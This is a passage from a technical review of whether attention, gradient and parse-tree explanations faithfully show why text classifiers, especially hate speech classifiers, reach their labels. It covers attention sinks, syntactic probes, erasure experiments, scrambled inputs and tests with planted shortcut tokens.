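|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59 | 52 | 46 | 29 |
| LSTM | 56 | 44 | 48 | 20 |
| GRU | 57 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| CNN | 45 | 27 | 47 | 16 |
| MLP | 41 | 17 | 43 | 15 |

BERT's attention was the least informative of the five. Deleting the word with the highest attention changed only 4.8% of decisions with ordinary BERT, and only 8.0% even with both repairs.

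The gradient gains most from the scaling because changing the weight of a word with a large $s$ has a large effect on the output. The gradient, unlike the raw weight, reflects this effect.

It is less clear that the explanations themselves became more faithful. The scaled classifiers are different models, and their decisions may simply be easier to change. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that scaling also improved the results of three methods that do not use attention, as one would expect if the classifiers had become more sensitive to deletion in general. Deleting random words from the inputs to both the scaled and unscaled classifiers would show how much of the improvement comes from this sensitivity. Scaling may also have a drawback for hate speech, which they did not test. It gives each word a score that ignores context, which might encourage a classifier to rely on trigger words.

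### A claim about "contextual triggers"

*Identifying Contextual Triggers in Hate Speech Texts Using Explainable Large Language Models* (Kodati and Lakkireddy, 2025) presents a system that classifies posts and highlights the words that supposedly led to the label. It uses RoBERTa, followed by a recurrent layer and several attention heads. In the paper's example, "They are ruining our country", the system marks "ruining" and "country". Ordinary trigger words affect the label largely regardless of context, so a *contextual* trigger is presumably a word that affects it only alongside certain other words.

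The highlighted words come from an attention head trained to reproduce the words that people marked in HateXplain. One passage describes it as one of the classifier's attention heads, but the diagram shows it on a separate branch that does not lead to the label. If the diagram is right, replacing all of the head's weights with random numbers would not change any label. The highlighting would then predict what annotators would mark, rather than explain the classifier's decision.

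The reported tests do not settle whether the system's explanations are faithful. Their overlap with the human marks, an F1 of 0.553, measures plausibility. The paper's abstract gives a comprehensiveness of 0.524, but its results table gives 0.261, which is also the abstract's figure for a different measure. If 0.261 is right, it is well below the 0.424 that Mathew and colleagues reported for attention in BERT trained on human marks. The paper gives no figure for sufficiency. It also reports agreement with two post-hoc methods (0.603 and 0.581) and a "fidelity" of 0.752, without explaining how they were calculated. These figures would be more relevant than the overlap with human marks if readers knew what they measured.

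A deletion test with random words as a baseline would show whether the highlighted words influenced the label. Posts that the system misclassifies would be especially informative. If the system calls a harmless post hateful, the highlighted words should be the ones that caused the mistake, even if no annotator would have marked them.

To test the claim about context, we also need to keep the word and change the words around it. For example, "They are ruining our country" could become "Potholes are ruining our country". If "ruining" is a contextual trigger, deleting it should lower the probability of hate much more in the first sentence than in the second. If the effect is the same in both, "ruining" is an ordinary trigger word.

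### Attention sinks

In current language models, much of the attention goes to an attention sink, a token that may have no meaning. It is usually the first token of the text, often a marker that only signals the beginning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and co-workers on a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across the model's layers, and 83% in one layer.

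The usual explanation for high attention on the first token starts with softmax, which forces the weights to add up to 1. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a head must therefore put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that in models that generate text from left to right, every later token can draw on the first one, which cannot draw on any of them. If the first token is only a marker, its vector contains nothing about the text that follows, so a high weight on it cannot indicate a reason for the label.

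Sinks differ between heads and between kinds of model. *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama 3 8B and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, the sink moves around and often falls on white space or on the symbols that stand for missing words. It also reports that sink tokens consistently have the smallest norm, so scaling the weights by the norm should make a sink look less important.

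Leaving the sink out of a heat-map and rescaling the other weights makes the map easier to read, but it can be misleading. Suppose a head puts 0.97 of its attention on the start marker, 0.02 on "African" and 0.01 on "boy". After rescaling, "African" gets 0.67 and looks like the main reason for the label, although the head took almost nothing from it. If the input has no start marker, the first word may become the sink because of its position, and a post that begins with "Muslims" could then make the classifier seem to rely heavily on an identity term.

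Deletion tests don't easily separate attention sinks from the tokens that are reasons for a prediction either. Xiao and co-workers found that a model processing a long stream of text breaks down if it discards the first few tokens. A deletion test could therefore rate a meaningless marker as one of the most important tokens, because the model doesn't work properly without it, whatever the text is about.

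Researchers still disagree about whether sinks only absorb spare attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews the research and cites one analysis that treats the sink as a way of doing nothing, and a more recent one that finds it encodes global information that affects the output. If the second view is right, a heat-map that leaves out the sink omits part of the computation. These findings come mostly from models that generate text, so researchers would need to measure the strength of sinks in a fine-tuned hate speech classifier separately. Some newer designs add gates that can suppress sinks. Their heat-maps may be easier to read, but the weights still leave out the value vectors, which determined both the size and the direction of each word's effect in the worked example.

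## Whether classifiers use sentence structure at all

A heat parse tree colours phrases even if the classifier would give the same words the same label in any order. As an explanation of the role grammar played in the classification, it would then be wrong, however sensible it looked. So one has to ask whether sentence structure had any effect before asking which phrase mattered.

A syntactic explanation of a classifier's label depends on the claim that the grammar of that particular sentence affected the label. This is easy to confuse with two broader claims. The first is that a program can read a sentence's grammar from the model's internal states, for example that "them" is the object of "send". The second is that the model uses this information for some task, such as guessing a hidden word. There is plenty of evidence that grammar can be read from a model's internal states, mixed evidence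 that models use it, and very little evidence that it affects the labels that hate speech classifiers assign.

### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a parser. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of its grammatical partner. They compared these predictions with dependency trees for Wall Street Journal articles. Their baselines were rules that always pick the word at a fixed distance, such as the next one.

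| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The result for direct objects is impressive, since no one trained BERT to identify them. For an adjective and its noun, such as "African" and "boy", the best attention head is only slightly more accurate than always picking the next word, so much of BERT's apparent knowledge of grammar could come from word position.

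No single head parses whole sentences well. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, came to the same conclusion for BERT and RoBERTa. They also found that fine-tuning BERT on two classification tasks did not substantially change the relations they could extract. The specialised heads therefore seem to survive the training that turns BERT into a classifier, but they might survive even if the classifier didn't use them.

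Clark and colleagues got better results by combining all the heads. They trained a small model that found the right partner for 61% of words from the attention weights alone, and for 77% when it also had a vector for each word. With attention weights from a mostly untrained BERT, the 77% fell to 30%. They say they want to know what BERT has learned, not to explain its predictions.

### Reading a tree from BERT's vectors

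A probe is a small model trained to read a property out of a network's internal states. Hewitt and Manning (2019) built one for whole dependency trees in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It uses the number of links between two words in the tree. In "Max is an African boy", the other four words each link directly to "boy", so any two of them are two links apart.

The probe learns a single matrix $B$ that transforms BERT's word vectors $h$ so that squared distances between them match these counts as closely as possible:

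$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Squaring the distance makes it possible to match the counts. If "boy" is at the origin and the other four words are each one unit away, in directions at right angles to one another, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between any two of those four is 2, which is the right count. Without squaring, two words could be 1 from "boy" and 2 from each other only if they were on opposite sides of it, and four words can't all be opposite one another.

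Hewitt and Manning recover a tree by connecting the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The table gives the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction. ELMo is a recurrent language model slightly older than BERT.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before it adds context | 26.8% |
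| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

These scores count individual links, so a probe can score well and still get few whole trees right. Wu, Peng and Smith (2021), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, used a different linear probe on RoBERTa. It got 81.7% of links right, including their labels and directions, but got the whole tree right for only 13.9% of sentences. A parser that could also adjust RoBERTa got the whole tree right for 50.3%.

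More recent models encode grammar too. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) studied three models that turn sentences into vectors for searching and comparing texts. Linear probes on the word vectors identified parts of speech with up to 89% accuracy and could also identify dependency labels. The researchers then broke the word vectors into 64 reusable components. For one component, 92% of the words that activated it most were adjectives modifying a noun, as "African" modifies "boy". Because a parser supplied the labels, the probes were trained to match the parser's output, including its mistakes.

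### When the probe does the work

A probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of finding the answer in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by using a made-up grammar. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. If "African" was assigned to the last word, it attached to the last word in every sentence. Nothing in English follows these rules, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real grammar minus its accuracy on the made-up grammar.

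| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real links | Made-up links | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear (no hidden layer) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Simple probes were more selective, especially for parts of speech, where a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones.

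This objection is weaker against the structural probe. Hewitt and Manning did not run a control task, but their baselines also test whether the probe could succeed by memorising words. In one baseline, the probe used ELMo's vectors without context, which identify each word and so provide all the information that memorising needs. It did worse than a baseline that links each word to the next, so it could not learn to parse from word identity.

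*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, which is that only the probe can supply the random answers because no model would encode them. But the vectors do encode each word's identity, and the random answer depends only on that. A high score on the made-up task may therefore partly reflect the vectors. The paper's own probe reached 74.5% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is still used as a check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, presents it as a way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model.

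Even a perfect probe would not show whether a classifier uses sentence structure. Stanford NLP's introduction to the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, says that a probe answers only a "proxy question": whether the model encodes a property in a form that this probe can extract.

### Erasing grammar from the vectors

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They train a linear probe for the property, find the directions in the vector space that it relies on, and flatten the vectors along them. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new vector is

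$$h' = h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

so if $w$ is (1, 0, 0), the vector (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2). They then train another probe on what is left and repeat the process until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they check how well BERT can still predict words.

Removing any direction from a vector does damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives percentages for masked words, which BERT had to predict from context.

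| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words right: before | Words right: random removal | Words right: property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Parts of speech (12 classes) | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

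Parts of speech matter. Removing them lowered the score by almost 24 points, while random removal lowered it by about 2. The drop was much larger for grammatical words such as determiners (82% to 17%) than for nouns (43% to 34%).

The phrase results are the most relevant to constituency trees, which mark where phrases start and end. A probe can find these boundaries fairly well, but erasing them hardly affected BERT's predictions. When the input included the words being predicted, accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% for phrase starts. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since these figures come from erasing them after the last layer. Erasing them in the middle layers had more effect, though the drop in accuracy was still small for phrase starts.

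Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, but their evidence is weak. A BERT-base vector has 768 numbers, so removing 820 directions leaves nothing, and removing random directions does the same damage. When BERT could see the words, the procedure removed 738 directions. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. By the researchers' own rule, if random removal does similar damage, there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

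The method also removes only the information a linear probe can find, and a later layer may be able to recover the rest. But it shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model uses a property. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt the model's performance, though six is a small number for a correlation.

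### Changing one reading into another

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, changed the grammar in BERT's vectors instead of deleting it. They used sentences with one word hidden and two valid parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling". The missing word is "were" if she saw both, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

Their program takes the vectors from one layer of BERT and adjusts them in small steps until a probe outputs the parse the researchers want. It then passes the altered vectors through the remaining layers. If BERT uses the same information as the probe, its prediction should shift to the word that fits the new parse.

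BERT's guesses did change as predicted when the adjustment used a probe for distances in the tree. Across 243 sentences of this form, imposing the "were" parse made plural verbs more likely, and the effect was statistically significant for changes made in layers 6 to 14, among others. A second set of 60 sentences gave similar results. Adjustments using a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect, although that probe also recovered the trees well. The distance probe results are better evidence that BERT uses sentence structure than the erasure results for dependency labels, because the change was specific and its effect was in the predicted direction. However, the adjustment may also have changed something that goes along with the parse, such as a general expectation of plurals.

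Tucker and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. They gave it sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope. The probes read trees from this model's vectors very well too, but imposing one parse or the other had only small and inconsistent effects on its answers. The effects depended more on which layer they altered than on which parse they imposed.

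A fine-tuned hate speech classifier resembles the second model more than the first, because it can ignore grammar if its labels don't depend on it, whereas guessing a missing verb often requires grammar. Tucker and colleagues say their negative result is not proof, and it rests on one model and two sentence patterns. Still, grammar could be read from both models but had a clear effect in only one.

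### Shuffled tweets

Scrambling a text is a cruder test, but it can be run directly on a hate speech classifier. Mastromattei et al. gave BERT tweets with the words reversed or in random order. Here are the accuracies, with their variation over ten runs:

| What BERT reads | Davidson | Waseem and Hovy | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tweets | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.02 |
| Reversed tweets | 0.66 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
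| Shuffled tweets | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |

They take these results as a sign that hate speech detection is "quite sensitive to syntax". But on the Davidson set, the difference is one percentage point, well within the variation between runs, and macro-F1 fell by only 0.01. The heat parse trees that annotators judged came from a model trained on this dataset, so the study's claims about structures such as "[Subject] is [Object: African]" concern the only one of the three datasets where word order made no measurable difference to BERT.

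The way the Davidson tweets were chosen may help explain this. The collectors searched Twitter for terms from HateBase, an online list of hateful words. Mastromattei et al. expected this to make single words less informative, because tweets with any of the three labels could contain a listed term. But some of those terms are much more offensive than others, and shuffling a tweet doesn't remove them.

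Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, cite several studies in which BERT often made similar predictions for normal and scrambled sentences.

The Davidson result is limited evidence. This BERT was less accurate than a program that always answers "offensive", and a model that has learned little from the tweets can lose little accuracy when they are scrambled. Two versions with similar average scores can also label many tweets differently. If one is right on 67% of tweets and the other on 66%, they could in principle disagree on two-thirds of them. Counting how many labels changed would have been more informative.

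The paper does not make clear whether the researchers scrambled the tweets before training or only for the test, which also affects what the result shows. If they trained BERT on scrambled tweets, the result shows that a classifier can do equally well without word order, but one trained on normal tweets might still use it. If they scrambled only the test tweets, the result is direct evidence about a classifier trained on normal tweets.

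The drops of 19 and 23 points on the Waseem and Hovy set may be partly due to failed training rather than the loss of syntax. About 69% of those tweets have the most common label, so an accuracy of 0.50 is far worse than always guessing that label. Losing the grammar should not push a classifier below that baseline, since all the words are still there. The accuracy of the scrambled versions also varied about ten times as much between runs, as one would expect if some runs had failed.

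A classifier can depend on word order without using syntax. Shuffling breaks up fixed expressions as well as clauses, so a classifier that had memorised the phrase "go back home" would perform worse even if it had learned no grammar. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together and might have helped separate the two effects, but the reversed and shuffled results are too close to tell apart.

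### The same words in a different structure

A better test keeps the sentences natural and changes only how the words fit together. HANS does this for classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. Its sentence pairs are built to catch models that predict "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. For example, "The judges heard the actors resigned" does not imply "The judges heard the actors".

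Wu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on HANS. When the second sentence was a continuous stretch of words from the first, RoBERTa was right 99.7% of the time if the second followed logically from the first, but only 25.8% of the time if it did not. It had mostly learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a good reason for it. Their probe recovered 81.7% of dependency links from the same kind of model, so the classifier mostly decided without using the grammatical information that was largely available to it.

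RoBERTa did make some use of structure. In another group of pairs, the first sentence was like "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" and the second was like "The banker stopped the actor". RoBERTa correctly rejected 68.1% of these, whereas a rule based only on shared words would have rejected none. A classifier's reliance on structure can therefore vary between constructions, and a single score for a dataset averages over them.

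The same could be done for hate speech with pairs such as "Immigrants insulted locals" and "Locals insulted immigrants". Both sentences are grammatical and use the same words, so only word order can explain a change in a classifier's output. If the classifier gives both the same probabilities, a tree that presents "immigrants" as important *because* it is the subject is wrong.

KERMIT can in principle tell such sentences apart, but its vectors for them are very similar. It counts 44 subtrees in each sentence, and swapping the two nouns changes only 13 of them. Those 13 are among the larger subtrees, which KERMIT gives less weight, and they make up less than half a percent of the vector's squared length. A classifier could learn to use that difference, but the words and grammatical labels, which are the same in both sentences, are much easier to learn from.

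### What a parse adds to accuracy

Supporters of KERMIT can reasonably reply that the shuffled-tweet test covered only BERT, and that KERMIT doesn't need to find grammar in a string of words because it receives the parse tree directly. Adding KERMIT raised BERT's accuracy by 5 or 6 points on each of the three hate speech datasets. With XLNet, the gain reached 21 points on the Davidson set, from 0.47 to 0.68.

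But as in the original KERMIT experiments, the gain may come from the words in the tree rather than the grammar. The size of the XLNet improvement makes this more likely, because XLNet alone performed extremely badly and almost any second source of information about the words might have improved it greatly.

Adding syntax to well-trained models makes little difference. Glavaš and Vulić first trained BERT and RoBERTa to produce dependency trees, and the models did so about as well as the best parsers of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on other tasks and compared them with copies that had skipped the parsing stage.

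| Accuracy (%) | BERT | BERT after parsing | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| The same question on HANS | 53.3 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 92.4 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Reasoning about social situations | 60.7 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 66.5 |

BERT had the largest gain, 3.4 points, on HANS, where grammar matters most, but RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on the same test. Learning to parse might have overwritten other useful knowledge, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the original parameters frozen during the parsing stage. This did not produce consistent gains either.

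They did find some larger improvements for multilingual models. On a test of everyday reasoning in Turkish, the parsing stage raised accuracy from 52.0% to 57.4%. When they instead trained the model to guess hidden words in the same Turkish sentences, without trees, accuracy rose to 56.4%, so most of the apparent benefit of syntax came from seeing more Turkish. The KERMIT studies have no comparable control.

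Glavaš and Vulić's experiment tests KERMIT only indirectly, because it used dependency trees and gave the models earlier practice at parsing rather than a parse of each new sentence. Wu and colleagues came closer. They ran a parser on every input, during both training and testing, and fed its dependency tree to a graph network on top of RoBERTa. The average score on a standard collection of eight language tasks rose from 86.4 to 86.7. On the sentiment task, which is the most like hate speech detection because it labels single sentences, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 94.7%, but with a larger RoBERTa it fell from 96.1% to 95.9%. Graphs of meaning, which link each verb to its participants and leave out words like the "to" in "to apply", did somewhat better, averaging 87.0.

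Wu and colleagues also found that the graphs of meaning helped more when training data was scarce. On one task the gain was 0.2 points with 392,000 training examples and 2.6 points with 392. A similar effect could explain part of KERMIT's success in its original experiments, which used 11% of the usual data and kept BERT frozen. A parse may make up for limited training, in which case it would offer little advantage over a well-trained classifier.

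Training KERMIT with the wrong trees would show how much it gains from grammar. For each tweet, a program could take the tree of another tweet of the same length and put the original words at its leaves. The classifier would still receive every word and a realistically shaped tree, but the tree would no longer describe the sentence. If accuracy stayed at 0.72 on the Davidson set, the improvement over BERT would not depend on correct syntax. If it fell back towards 0.67, that would be the first good evidence that the parse was helping, and the same swap on single tweets would show which labels depended on it.

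## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Deletion tests evaluate an explanation by how a classifier responds to altered texts, and those responses can be hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting up the reason for a decision in advance and checking whether the explanation finds it. They usually plant a word that determines the label of any training text containing it. If the classifier learns to rely on that word, a faithful heat-map should mark it.

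A model can do well on designed data without using the intended feature, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, so planting a word does not guarantee that the model uses it. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) instead built small recurrent networks by hand. These networks solved their tasks perfectly, but all five explanation methods tested on them produced wrong heat-maps. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a known program into a transformer, but notes that results on such models may not carry over to trained ones. For text classifiers, the better compromise is to plant words and check that the model uses them.

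### Planted tokens

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted made-up tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, one token always meant label 0 and another label 1. In another version, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present. In the last, both tokens appeared and the label depended on which came first.

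Classifiers trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the planted test texts right, so they had learned the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50% right, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

The table shows the share of top places in the ranking that went to planted tokens in the toxicity comments (one place for the single token, two for the others).

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
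|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT but the worst method for the LSTM in the single-token test, so a method that has worked on one kind of network needs testing again on another. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length also lowered BERT's single-token score from 0.99 to 0.41. The results come from one training run per classifier. The planted tokens were new to BERT's vocabulary, so the gradient's length may do less well with ordinary words.

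The ordered pair is the closest this study comes to grammar. A heat-map only has to mark both tokens to get a perfect score, and it would mark the same two if their order made no difference. Bastings and colleagues deliberately left out syntactic shortcuts because they doubted a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also modifies datasets so that the right explanation is known, and recommends testing new methods this way before deploying them. Text shortcuts can still be hard to find. In *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a method for classifiers that read images and text together flagged every planted image shortcut but only 73.8% of the text ones.

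### Planted actors

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural shortcut. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, with one actor's name appearing only in negative reviews and another's only in positive ones. Although the names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original name in positive reviews with the "bad" actor's lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and replacing the one in negative reviews with the "good" actor's lowered it from 70% to 33%.

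To trace the effect, they ran the classifier on a review with the bad actor's name and again with a neutral name, then copied the activity of one component from the second run into the first. If the output changed, that component had contributed to the effect. A few attention heads in the last layers contributed most, by attending to the name and pushing the output towards a label. These heads depended on the first layer's feed-forward part, which seems to retrieve what the model has learned about the name.

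They confirmed this with the reverse test, in which they kept a neutral name in the text and copied in only the activity that the bad actor's name produced along this route. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the name itself, so the route accounted for more than half of the name's effect but not all of it.

Their explanation method, Head-based Token Attribution, multiplies a head's attention weight on a token by how strongly the information taken from that token favours one label, the same product that gave the true contributions in the worked example on attention. They tested it on 1,000 positive reviews, each in two versions, one with the bad actor's name and one with a neutral name. Head-based Token Attribution and LIME separated the two kinds of name about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. Head-based Token Attribution left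 a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and it needed one run of the classifier, while LIME needed 3,000.

Switching off the attention heads that the method identified reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that those heads mattered. But Eshuijs and colleagues tested the method on the same shortcut they had studied before designing it. They also warn that a final full stop may collect information from the whole sentence, and the method would then highlight the full stop.

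In some tests, the right explanation is only partly known. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested Shapley-based scores for a model's internal features on 100 pairs of texts that differed by one edit. The scores identified the edited features at 0.52 for removals and 0.79 for insertions, where 0.5 is chance. However, the model's output moved in the expected direction for only 77% of the removals and 70% of the insertions, so some of the scores counted as errors may have been correct.

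### Explanations of classifiers that learned nothing

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated sequences of 20 tokens and gave them random labels, so no token or position could predict the label. One dataset mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another had only full stops and commas, and the third contained different punctuation marks in random order. Each had 8,000 training and 1,000 test sequences.

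Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level. They then applied six explanation methods and recorded the highest-scoring token in each test sequence. With a method that had no positional bias, the top token would fall in each of the 20 positions about 5% of the time.

They measured the departure from this with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $P$ is the observed distribution of top tokens, $U$ the even one and $M$ their average, the distance is

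$$\text{JS}(P,U)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If one position came first a third of the time and the other 19 shared the rest equally, the distance would be 0.32. The same formula also gives the average distance between two training runs, which measures consistency, and between one method and the other five, which measures how unusual that method is.

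The table shows the distance from the even distribution, averaged over the six methods.

| Dataset | Position bias: BERT | Position bias: ModernBERT | Token bias: BERT | Token bias: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The explanations clearly ranked some positions first more often than others. The most extreme value was 0.66, for the plain gradient on ModernBERT with full stops and commas. Ranking one position first three-quarters of the time would give about that value, and the gradient did tend to rank the first token highest. A method from the same family found nearly every planted token in BERT.

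ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had less token bias in 15 of 18. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, but the results don't show that reducing one bias increases the other. With only two models, it is just as likely that ModernBERT happens to be better on one measure and worse on the other.

It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from the methods rather than the classifiers. Even a classifier trained on random labels may react slightly more to the first token, and an explanation that marks that token would then be correct. But the methods disagreed about the same classifiers. In the case where the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.66, LIME had 0.07, so at least one of them was a poor guide to which tokens mattered most.

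Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not expose the problem. Both were close to zero for all six methods because the output barely changed whichever token the researchers removed.

In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues used real text. They joined either three sentences that described causes and effects or three that did not, and included all six possible orders, so the explanations should not have favoured any position. Both classifiers learned the task almost perfectly, but BERT's explanations still favoured the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal language, where there was no signal word to find. Harmless posts also lack a signal word for a hate speech classifier to find.

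The random-label control would be easy to apply to KERMIT. If KERMIT were trained on shuffled labels, any pattern that remained in the average heat parse tree could not be a reason for a label. The pattern would show how much colour a node gets from its place in the tree.

### Different words, the same phrase

In an earlier study, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) asked whether explanation methods that select different words at least select the same phrase. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and compared six methods. Some of the disagreement was systematic. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 two-word phrases such as "the ships", and gradient × input selected the determiner in 899 of them.

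A word scored 1 if both methods in a pair chose it and 0.5 if only one did, and agreement was the average score of the chosen words. If one method marks "African" and the other marks "boy", agreement is 0.5 on words, the minimum, but 1 on phrases, because both words belong to "an African boy". Average agreement was 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for random choices.

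A stricter comparison in the same study weakens this apparent support for explaining decisions through phrases. When the researchers shuffled each method's scores within a sentence, agreement between the real and shuffled scores averaged about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases. Real agreement was only about 0.03 higher in both cases, so most of the gain from phrases comes from their larger size as targets. With a different rule for how many words to select, however, every method beat its shuffled scores on both words and phrases. A comparison with arbitrary groups of neighbouring words would show whether grammar helped at all.

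The phrases were also flat, not nested as in a constituency tree, so we can infer little from the result about the upper nodes of a heat parse tree. A phrase can also be too coarse a unit. Two methods that agree on "an African boy" may disagree on whether "African" or "boy" was responsible, and someone looking for prejudice needs to know which it was. Kamp and colleagues make a similar point about tasks where the difference between a noun and its modifier matters.

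Agreement between explanation methods does not guarantee that they are faithful. It has been cautiously suggested as a stand-in for faithfulness, because a finding confirmed by different means is more likely to be right, but explanation methods are often similar. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, for example, share much of their arithmetic and can share its errors. A method that disagrees with the others can also be right. With BERT and the ordered pair, the gradient's length found every planted token, while three of the other four methods in the table found fewer than half.

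In the random-label experiments, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the strongest token bias in four. This partly follows from how the measures are defined, since a method whose distribution is far from several nearly even ones must also be far from the even distribution.

### Retraining the same classifier

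Retraining a classifier on the same data with a different random seed can also change its explanations. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times on 10,000 ten-word sentences. The two classes differed only in whether their sentences contained "John" or "James". They kept 100 equally accurate models and explained their decisions with LRP.

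Only the name received high relevance, and the explanations were nearly identical across models. Training on shuffled sentences made them slightly less stable. LRP's success here is useful because the right answer was known, but the test involved a transformer and a single word, not KERMIT's step from numbers back to subtrees.

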